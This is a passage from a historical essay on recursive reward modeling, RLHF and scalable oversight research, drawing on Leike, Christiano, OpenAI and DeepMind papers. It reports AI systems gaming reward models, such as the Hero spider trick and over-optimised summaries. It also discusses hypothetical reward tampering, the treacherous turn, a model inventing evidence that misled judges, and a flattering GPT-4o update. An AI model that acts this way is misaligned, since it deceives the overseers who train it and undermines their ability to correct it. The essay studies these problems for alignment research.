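Leike agreed this was important and said DeepMind was thinking about it, but he considered it outside the scope of the agenda. He thought aligning a single agent with a single user was the hardest technical part of the problem. Dai replied that the two problems are not so easy to separate, and that researchers should be clear about what would remain unsolved, so as not to make alignment look easier than it is. Dai's objection is a good one, because an agent can't learn an intention that the user doesn't have. But the exchange also shows that Leike was willing to leave a large part of alignment for other work.

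### Judging and doing

Leike and colleagues also assumed that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. This would let a user train an agent to do things the user can't, such as a backflip.

They gave the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. This can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but a proposed route can be checked quickly. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

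Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer "no" can be as hard as answering the question yourself. Leike and colleagues thought judging would again be easier than answering if the user also asked for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to write. This is less convincing now, because in the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model learned in training to support its wrong answers with invented evidence, and human judges accepted more of those wrong answers.

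The assumption is also only that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, and evaluation can still be too slow for training. Evaluating a new kind of power station, for example, might take five years, even though that is easier than spending thirty years inventing it. Sometimes evaluation is the harder task, as when a programmer hides a flaw that reviewers struggle to find. Such cases don't refute the assumption, which is about "many tasks", but they limit what a user can train an agent to do.

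### How the recursion works

Leike and colleagues listed outcomes that people can't easily evaluate because they are too technical (machine code), too complex (a company's computer network) or may appear only after a long delay (a new gene's effect on an ecosystem). They wrote that tasks with such outcomes "cannot be solved with reward modeling by unaided humans". They had also described as a stopgap any alignment method that doesn't keep working as agents become more capable, so by their own standard, reward modeling with an unaided user was a stopgap.

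Recursive reward modeling was their way to get past this limit. One of their examples was an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to give feedback would take far too long, so the process might go like this:

1. The user decides what to look for, such as the plot, the characters, the prose and the grammar.
2. The user trains an assistant for each of these with reward modeling. One learns to summarise plots, for example, and another to check spelling and grammar.
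3. The main agent writes some novels, and the assistants report on them.
4. The user judges the novels with the help of the reports.
5. A reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the main agent trains against it.

If an assistant's task is still too hard to judge, the user breaks down the evaluation of that task in the same way. An agent that has learned one task can then help evaluate a harder one. In the paper's notation, agent A₁ learns from the user alone, then each agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate Aₖ.

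Leike used a different example, the design of an advanced computer chip, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). Not even an expert could fully understand the design, but the user knows which aspects matter, such as the chip's speed and how hot it gets, and can train an assistant to report on each. Leike said that at the bottom of this structure there have to be tasks that a person can judge just by looking.

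The user breaks down only the evaluation, whereas in the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification the expert broke down the question itself. The main agent can write the novel in any way, which leaves room for ideas no person would have had. Leike and colleagues wanted to keep that possibility, and gave the example of a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. The disadvantage is that the user may learn nothing about how the agent arrived at its result.

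The list of things to check also has to be complete. If nobody trains an assistant to look for plagiarism, the agent can fill its novel with passages from other people's books without penalty. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose a list and another could point out what was missing. In the interview, Leike expected human experts to write the lists at first, and thought this might work for a recursion three to five levels deep. He thought training agents to write them was a long way off.

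### Plans, weaknesses and induction

Leike and colleagues described the power of the recursion in terms of logical formulas, much as Irving and colleagues had done for debate. A reader of the LessWrong post didn't see how breaking down a task corresponds to such formulas, so Leike gave an example.

One agent proposes a plan, x, another looks for its biggest weakness, y, and the user decides whether the plan passes. The first agent needs a plan that survives every possible criticism, which is the same ∃x ∀y pattern as in debate. Deeper recursion makes the formula longer, as extra turns do in debate. Almost any formal statement that interests mathematicians can be written in this form with a finite number of alternations between ∃ and ∀, so Leike and colleagues thought the scheme might cover a very wide range of tasks.

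Christiano remarked in the same discussion that the analogy is loose, because training doesn't really find the best action at each step. If the critic misses the plan's worst weakness, the plan has been tested only against the criticisms the critic found.

There was also an argument for why the final agent might be aligned, which works like a proof by induction in mathematics:

1. The user can judge A₁'s task directly, so reward modeling produces an aligned A₁.
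2. If Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, it gives the user honest and useful help in judging Aₖ. With good enough judgments, reward modeling produces an aligned Aₖ.
3. Therefore every agent in the sequence is aligned, however capable it is.

Leike and colleagues said this argument holds only if reward modeling produces aligned agents in the first place and the errors don't grow out of control. Unlike a mathematical statement, which is either true or false, an agent can be slightly misaligned, and its slightly bad advice may make the next agent worse.

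If each round of training adds 2 percentage points of error, and each agent also inherits some multiple of the previous agent's error, the total depends on that multiple. If each agent inherits half the previous error, the total never exceeds 4%. After five levels, the total reaches 10% if each agent inherits all of the previous error, and 62% if it inherits double. The agenda left open whether the process would correct mistakes or amplify them. Leike and colleagues suggested using groups of agents, or training agents to look for each other's mistakes. A year later, Leike said they still hadn't done much work on the problem.

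### Five challenges and ten remedies

The longest part of the agenda is about what could go wrong with reward modeling, even without recursion. Leike and colleagues named five challenges and discussed ten approaches that might help.

| Challenge | What could go wrong | Some of the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford to give enough feedback | Use existing videos and text; accept feedback in ordinary language; give feedback on both details and the whole; ask about cases where the model is uncertain |
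| Feedback distribution | The reward model misjudges unfamiliar behaviour | Keep giving feedback during training; build in better assumptions about how to generalise |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits the reward model or interferes with the reward | Keep giving feedback; train other agents to find weaknesses |
| Unacceptable outcomes | One mistake does serious damage | Give feedback on hypothetical situations; let the agent plan ahead with a model of its environment; block dangerous actions |
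| Reward-result gap | The reward model is right, but the agent fails to learn from it | Adjust the rewards to the agent's shortcomings; train on difficult cases |

Leike and colleagues estimated that the films listed on the Internet Movie Database run to about 500,000 hours. If labelling took ten times as long as watching, annotating them all at $10 an hour would cost about $50 million. The annotations would give a reward model a lot of information about what people want.

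"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) divided reward hacking into two problems. In reward gaming, the agent finds behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. In reward tampering, it interferes with the feedback, the code or the computer memory that holds the reward. For example, players have found a way to run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario World, so an agent could in theory rewrite its own score. An agent that plans ahead might have no reason to do this if it judges possible futures by its current reward model, because a future with a fake high score would contain nothing that it currently values.

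The remedies could also interfere with each other. Searching for weaknesses in the reward model produces more cases for people to review, which could require more feedback than is practical to collect.

Leike and colleagues wrote that better reward models could in principle solve reward gaming, but that whether this would work in practice was "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". This suggests that they didn't consider the method a finished solution. Still, most of the ten remedies aim to make the reward model match the user's judgments or make the agent follow the reward model. They do little when the user's judgments are wrong, so for hard tasks the agenda depended on recursive reward modeling.

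### What happened when the feedback stopped

The agenda included a graph of reward gaming from a joint DeepMind and OpenAI experiment. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the 2017 method with recordings of an expert player. The agent began by imitating the expert, then improved through RLHF.

The researchers used nine Atari games, six of them from the 2017 experiments. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent that explores at random rarely gets anywhere in them. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons. In most runs a program with access to the real score made the comparisons, but in some the researchers hired people to make them.

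The expert's recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Without them, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. With both kinds of feedback, it became superhuman at Pong and Enduro.

Real people were clearly worse teachers than the program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beamrider. To encourage the agent, they sometimes preferred clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless. In Montezuma's Revenge people also penalised the agent for dying, although the game's score doesn't. These results count somewhat against the assumption that intentions are easy to learn, since even in simple games people's feedback often failed to convey the goal.

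The researchers then stopped updating the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although the new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start, they didn't do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

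Leike described one of these tricks in the Future of Life Institute interview. In Hero, the player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand very close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away. The reward model rewarded this because the shot seemed about to hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could repeat the trick.

When feedback continued during training, performance sometimes dropped, especially if the feedback contained mistakes, but the agents didn't keep hacking the reward. The researchers concluded that feedback during training was effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

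That conclusion is reasonable for Atari but doesn't extend far beyond it. Most of the feedback came from a program that had access to the real score, and even a human judge can see that the spider is still alive. Continued feedback wouldn't have stopped the robot's false grasp in 2017, because the judges also mistook it for a real one.

### How far can training push a reward model?

Researchers now call this effect over-optimisation and can describe it much more precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it compare pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and checked the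 results with the gold one.

They measured the amount of training by how far the language model had moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed one of two formulas:

- R(d) = d(α − βd), if the system writes n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.
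- R(d) = d(α − β log d), if the system learns by reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how quickly the real quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. In the top formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and disappears when d reaches 5. The researchers worked out this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

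Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalizing the language model for moving too far from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the original as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between predicted and real quality was about the same. This is mildly encouraging for the 2018 agenda, which counted the ability to plug more capable agents into the same set-up as an advantage, but the researchers compared only two sizes.

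Gao and colleagues also considered whether random errors in the reward model could explain the fall. If the reward model's score is the real quality plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average only half of any apparent improvement is real, but more training still improves the real quality. Since the real quality eventually fell, either the noise was of a different kind or the language model was finding something more like the trick with the spider.

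More feedback helps, but not quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, they found that the improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

A developer who lets K grow much faster than log M therefore risks over-optimising, and one who keeps K much smaller wastes some of the feedback. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Taken literally, it means that doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion, so the 2018 agenda's worry about the amount of feedback was well founded.

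The problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

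Reward hacking also appears when developers break an evaluation into parts, as recursive reward modeling requires. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. In one medical experiment, the score on the training criteria rose to 72%, while an independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In a science experiment, the independent score dropped 22 points from its peak. These rubrics are much simpler than a hierarchy of trained assistants, but the results show that splitting up the evaluation doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking.

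An imperfect reward model doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring ones does no harm. Over-optimisation depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that training finds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, lists knowing when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward as one of the field's most important open problems.

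In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the gold model defined what counted as good, so the feedback was never systematically wrong. The experiments measured how well a reward model captures an overseer's judgments, not whether those judgments are right. Over-optimisation is therefore a problem even with a perfect overseer, and it adds to the problem that recursion was meant to solve.

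### Was this Christiano's plan?

In the LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai asked whether the agenda was just part of Christiano's. Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively, and Dai was a little disappointed that DeepMind didn't seem to have a different approach.

Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure. When his group developed the idea, they thought amplification was quite different, closer to imitating how an expert reasons. He now understood it as a very broad framework, and joked that it wasn't obvious to him what didn't count as amplification. The paper describes recursive reward modeling as an instance of amplification.

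Christiano agreed that recursive reward modeling fitted his framework, iterated amplification, but believed the DeepMind group had arrived at it mostly independently. He wrote that both steps of amplification, making an agent more capable and training a faster agent from the result, have to preserve alignment. He expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty. He didn't think debate strictly fitted the framework, but he and Irving believed debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

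The evidence from 2017 doesn't show how Leike, Martic and Legg hoped to deal with tasks that people can't judge. This exchange doesn't either, but it does show their position seventeen months later. By November 2018 all three had signed a paper that said people couldn't use reward modeling on such tasks without help, and that proposed a way to help them. If Christiano was right that they had worked it out mostly by themselves, the idea that human feedback needs a larger scheme around it wasn't peculiar to him or to OpenAI.

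### Leike's view a year later

In a December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike, who then led DeepMind's agent alignment team, said the ambition of recursive reward modeling was to solve all of the specification problems. He replied "That's the claim" when the interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked whether this would allow a system to scale safely to superintelligence and beyond while staying aligned, provided researchers also solved some other problems.

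This is the strongest statement Leike made for the scheme, and a critic could fairly quote it. But Perry had included the condition in his question, and Leike went on to say that the scheme wouldn't make systems robust to unusual or hostile inputs, or give people good ways to check whether a system is safe. He added that an agent might have the right reward and still fail to learn the right behaviour. He also considered mesa-optimisers an open question. These are systems that develop their own goals during training, which may differ from the reward.

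He doubted that the method would work for subjects like moral philosophy. People can judge whether a book on ethics is original or interesting, but he didn't know how they could tell whether it had changed their values for the better. If nobody can judge even the simplest parts of a task, the recursion cannot start.

Leike called recursive reward modeling "one scalable alignment technique out of several" and wanted researchers to pursue as many approaches as possible in parallel. He was confident about basic reward modeling, which he said had worked on every problem his team had tried, including training agents to follow instructions in everyday language in 3D worlds. But the recursive version was still "only in the idea stage".

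One reason was that the team couldn't find a good task to test it on. The task had to be too hard for people to judge directly, yet easy enough for the agents of 2019 to learn. Leike considered chess, with a beginner as the judge and an assistant that coloured the squares under threat, but he thought this would teach researchers little, since computers could already play chess. He wanted to train agents that act in the world. He noted that OpenAI and the research organisation Ought were concentrating on systems that answer questions, and on fine-tuning language models.

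## What did the language-model papers of 2019 and 2020 say the method was for?

By 2019, OpenAI had moved RLHF from video games to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) described this as a step towards more scalable methods, such as amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) was mainly about producing better summaries. It did not name any of those three methods, but it said that people might need help from AI systems to judge harder tasks, and cited the amplification paper.

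Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. Irving co-wrote only the 2019 one, though Stiennon and colleagues thanked him for guidance on earlier stages of their project.

### Starting from a model that can already write

The Atari agents of 2017 started by pressing buttons more or less at random, whereas Ziegler and colleagues started with GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in web text. GPT-2 was the policy, and each word or part of a word it produced was an action. The reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that output a score, because scoring text requires language ability.

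Labellers read a piece of text and picked the best of four responses, so they had to read the text only once for every four responses. The reward model learned from their choices using the 2017 preference formula, extended from two options to four.

This starting point creates a new problem, because training for a high reward can ruin the model's ability to write. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

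R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the text the model responds to, y is its response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives this response, ρ(y | x) is the probability that the original model would give it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose training has made a response eight times as likely. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so with β at 0.1, the value for news summaries, the penalty is 0.21. A response that has become less likely gets a small bonus instead. The average logarithm of the change in likelihood, taken over the model's own responses, is the KL divergence, the measure that Gao and colleagues later used in their work on over-optimisation.

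The best possible policy under this combined reward has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal policy is the original model with its responses reweighted by their scores. If GPT-2 would write two summaries equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when β is 0.1, and 97% of the time when β is 0.03, the value used for Reddit posts. Gibberish that GPT-2 would almost never write stays rare unless the reward model gives it a very high score.

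Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's responses varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. In the style experiments, it also kept the text coherent, so the labellers could judge style alone. When the researchers removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

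If labellers prefer the wrong response, and GPT-2 could easily have written it, the penalty does little to stop training from favouring it.

### Happy stories and copied sentences

The simplest tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model was preferred to the original GPT-2 by labellers 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a model to score well on a program that recognised positive product reviews, and labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. This supports the basic argument for RLHF, that a model can learn a goal better from people's judgments than from a convenient stand-in.

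Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons for each of two collections, Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers found these results worrying because the model mostly copied sentences from the source. They also checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy.

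| Training after GPT-2 | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitating human summaries | 97% | 84% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| RLHF | 29% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 94% | 70% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The model was somewhat selective in what it copied, usually skipping a greeting or other uninformative opening. Copying is also an easy way to be accurate. The models that paraphrased often made false statements by swapping names or combining sentences. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions didn't mention copying.

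In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers preferred copied sentences to human summaries, although the researchers considered the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point. The paper suggests that labellers wanted to work quickly, and that choosing whichever summary had copied the source was very quick. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

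As with the false grasp of 2017, the reward model learned a preference that people really expressed but that didn't match what the researchers wanted. The cause was different, though, because anyone who reads a Reddit post carefully can judge a summary of it. The labellers needed more time or better incentives rather than a debate. The problem doesn't show up in a 96% success rate when the same labellers provide both the training data and the final scores. Ziegler and colleagues called such evaluation "perilous".

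Even the researchers disagreed about which of four responses was best. Two of them chose the same response about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller did so only about 40% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers suggested asking labellers to describe a problem with a summary instead of comparing it with others. Two people might name different faults as the worst but still agree that both are real.

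One failure came from a programming mistake rather than from human judgment. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line.

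### When to collect the feedback

The 2017 agents received feedback throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues tried both this and collecting all the labels before training, using only responses from the original GPT-2. The two methods worked equally well for style. For summaries, about two times out of three, labellers preferred the model that had received feedback during training.

Collecting feedback during training was hard to manage. A mistake in any part of the system could stop the rest from working, and labels had to come back in about half an hour. By the time the labelling company, Scale AI, identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. As a compromise, the researchers recommended collecting a large batch of comparisons, training on it, and then collecting another batch from the improved model.

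Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 and took much more care with the labellers. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, not by the number of summaries they judged. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the researchers answered labellers' questions in a chat room and held individual video calls with them. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2019 one, because labellers were choosing between two summaries instead of four.

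### Better summaries, at a price

The 2020 models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and were then trained with RLHF. The drift penalty now measured how far RLHF had moved a model from its imitation-trained version.

The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model was 70%, or 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. This model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all its human feedback had been about Reddit.

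These experiments gave a clearer reason not to rely on an automatic score. ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human one, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models. On summaries from the RLHF model, its agreement was no better than chance, while that of the learned reward models was still above chance.

The reward model was also biased towards long summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Optimising too hard for a high reward also made the summaries worse. For example, a 28-year-old man had asked Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and one over-optimised summary of his post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

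The models beat summaries written by Reddit users, not by skilled writers, and OpenAI acknowledged that the models probably hadn't reached human level. The researchers also didn't test how well a model would do if they spent the same money on excellent human summaries for it to imitate. So the results show that RLHF can improve greatly on imitating mediocre examples, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing summaries.

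This project took thousands of hours of human work, whereas the 2017 researchers needed about five hours for an Atari game. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning also took the equivalent of running one graphics processor for about 320 days. Good judgments about text were clearly no longer almost free, although the 2017 conclusion that feedback could be scaled up economically was still defensible for a company that would use the model widely.

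### A step towards what?

Ziegler and colleagues explained the larger purpose of their work in the introduction, where they wrote that language matters especially when an agent has to communicate with a person to help that person supervise it better. They cited the 2018 papers on debate, amplification and reward modeling. In the conclusion, they wrote that communication between people and AI systems is "a requirement for scalable reward learning methods", and gave the same three schemes as examples.

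Amplification and debate depend on language. An agent can show a person a backflip without words, but it needs them to argue about a transit plan or answer subquestions about the plan's cost. OpenAI's announcement made the same connection, describing the two schemes as methods that "target the reasoning behind preferences". The experiments on happy stories were therefore partly preparation for these schemes, though Ziegler and colleagues doubted that the language models of 2019 were ready to carry them out in full.

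By the standard used for the earlier papers, this is a claim that the method is a component of a solution to alignment. The researchers named larger schemes and explained why those schemes needed language models that could learn from people. They didn't discuss at length why unaided human judgment would fail, but each of the papers they cited did. A more immediate reason for the work was that reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that imitation misses.

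"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) instead presents the method mainly as a way to produce better summaries. Its abstract is about training objectives that poorly match summary quality, and its four main contributions are better summaries, better performance on new material, an analysis of the reward model and a public dataset. OpenAI described the short-term aim as finding out whether human feedback could "improve performance on useful tasks". Almost all of the paper's argument would make sense to a reader who wanted only a better summarising product and didn't care about superhuman AI.

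Stiennon and colleagues still wrote that "longer-term concerns" about misaligned AI were part of their motivation. A made-up fact in a summary is usually easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. In their statement on broader impacts, they called their techniques "promising steps towards mitigating the risks from such capable systems".

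They also wrote that the method suits tasks for which people can compare samples, such as translation, dialogue and music. They were "particularly interested" in extending it to tasks that people can't easily evaluate, where it's especially hard to find out whether a system is doing what its designer intended. Citing the amplification paper, they wrote that one approach was to train AI systems to help people evaluate quickly and accurately.

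OpenAI's announcement explained the idea more fully. If the tools that help people evaluate work are AI systems, human feedback can improve the tools, and people can then judge increasingly complicated work. This is the basic idea of recursive reward modeling, though the announcement didn't use that name. Its example was a question whose answer would take a person a lot of research to check. That is partly a problem of time, so the example mixed the two meanings of "scalable".

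*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) was last revised in February 2022, so its current wording may differ from the first version. But OpenAI made the same point about evaluation in its announcement, so it is unlikely that the idea was added later to answer critics.

The emphasis moved from long-term safety in 2019 to quality in 2020, but the researchers' claims for RLHF changed much less. In both years they called it a step and did not claim that it would be enough for tasks beyond human judgment. They were less specific in 2020 about what might come next. The 2019 paper named three possible schemes, whereas the 2020 paper had one sentence about helping evaluators and a citation.

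Stiennon and colleagues wrote more openly about other limits. They said the same techniques could train a model to manipulate people or make them dependent on it. They also wrote that their own judgment was a reasonable standard for summaries, but probably not for tasks on which people disagree about what is good. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that human feedback can train a model towards a chosen behaviour but isn't a way to decide what that behaviour should be. Leike and colleagues had left aside this question of whose intentions count in their 2018 paper.

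### Into a product

On 27 January 2022, in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company announced that models called InstructGPT were now the default in its API, the service through which other companies use its models. The method was close to the 2020 one, but the task was no longer a single kind of writing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described three steps:

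1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors.
2. Contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The model trained against the reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts.

Labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, to those of ordinary GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no less biased.

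RLHF initially made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. The final stage of training took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Both results suggest that RLHF was close to economical in the 2018 agenda's sense.

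Many of the remaining faults came from the feedback. When the model was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced several theories, probably because few of its training prompts had contained a false assumption. When it was asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, it wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the labellers had rewarded modesty too much because their instructions told them to value it.

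Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. They also wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, not to human values in general. Their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were each judged by only one person. In January 2022, Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* had reported that the model was "far from fully aligned". Leike told Axios that getting to what humans want requires having humans in the system, which means that human feedback is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

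The InstructGPT paper explains in a footnote that labellers generally skipped responses they lacked the expertise to evaluate. Yet InstructGPT followed some instructions about code and in other languages, though these made up only a tiny part of its training. The researchers hoped this meant that good behaviour could spread to tasks nobody had supervised. Unlike amplification or debate, this would get past the limits of human judgment without the overseer having to judge the hard task at all. But the evidence was a handful of examples, and the model's answer in the one published example about code wasn't quite correct.

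"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback", published in March 2022, discussed superhuman systems much more directly than the 2020 paper, "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback". It acknowledged that work on current models does not face the problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but called RLHF "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems", citing the 2018 papers on reward modeling, debate and amplification. It also said that alignment techniques "are not a panacea" and should be one tool among several. Christiano and Leike both co-wrote the paper, which appeared before ChatGPT and so described RLHF as a component before most of the public argument about the method.

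A product name can still mislead people about how a model was trained. According to *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, one of its API models, without reinforcement learning. The model learned to imitate human examples and responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF. People who drew conclusions about RLHF from the earlier model were studying a different use of human feedback.

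### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Human feedback is now one of several training signals. For example, OpenAI combined users' ratings with other rewards in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter them.

Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. These tasks have an algorithmic signal, in the terms of the 2018 amplification paper, so nobody has to compare responses. When a program can't easily check an answer, a language model can grade it against a written list of criteria, as in the 2026 experiments on rubrics in medicine and science. People decide the criteria, so their judgment still shapes the reward even if they never see most of the answers.

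Direct comparisons by people remain useful for qualities that are hard to measure with a test, such as tone, tact and helpfulness. The large developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from these comparisons.

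## Do later accounts agree with what was written at the time?

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published an account of his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He wrote that he had expected simple versions of the method to run into problems, and had built one so that people would start working on fixes. His essays from before 2017 support his claim that he expected problems, but the evidence for his motive is mostly his own memory, at least for the 2017 paper.

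### What Christiano remembered

Christiano began with views he said he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, evaluate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take actions that people evaluate highly. The alternatives he had in mind were writing down human values formally or defining a property such as having little impact on the world.

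He expected simple versions of this approach to run into difficulties, and possibly to be "totally unworkable", because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might take a treacherous turn, behaving well only until it can overpower the people overseeing it. By the time anyone gives it a low rating, it may be too late to correct it.

Christiano had long been interested in two possible remedies, iterated amplification and adversarial training, which means searching for situations where a system behaves badly and training it on them. But before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more boring reasons, and they had no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. The remedies also required learning from expensive feedback, so nobody could build them until that was practical. He therefore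 worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using only feedback that a program generated. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. Christiano then planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018, and a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of that year. A first attempt in mid-2017, using an older type of language model, didn't look promising enough to scale up.

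Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and, according to Christiano, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. He built a larger team in 2018. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Leike took over when Christiano left at the start of 2021.

### Checking his memory against the documents

| What Christiano recalled | Evidence from the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
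| He expected people's evaluations to be inadequate for some tasks | His May 2016 essay argued that ratings are reliable only if the overseer is better informed than the agent | Confirmed |
| He was already interested in amplification | His bootstrapping essay of December 2014, his October 2016 essay and his January 2017 slides | Confirmed |
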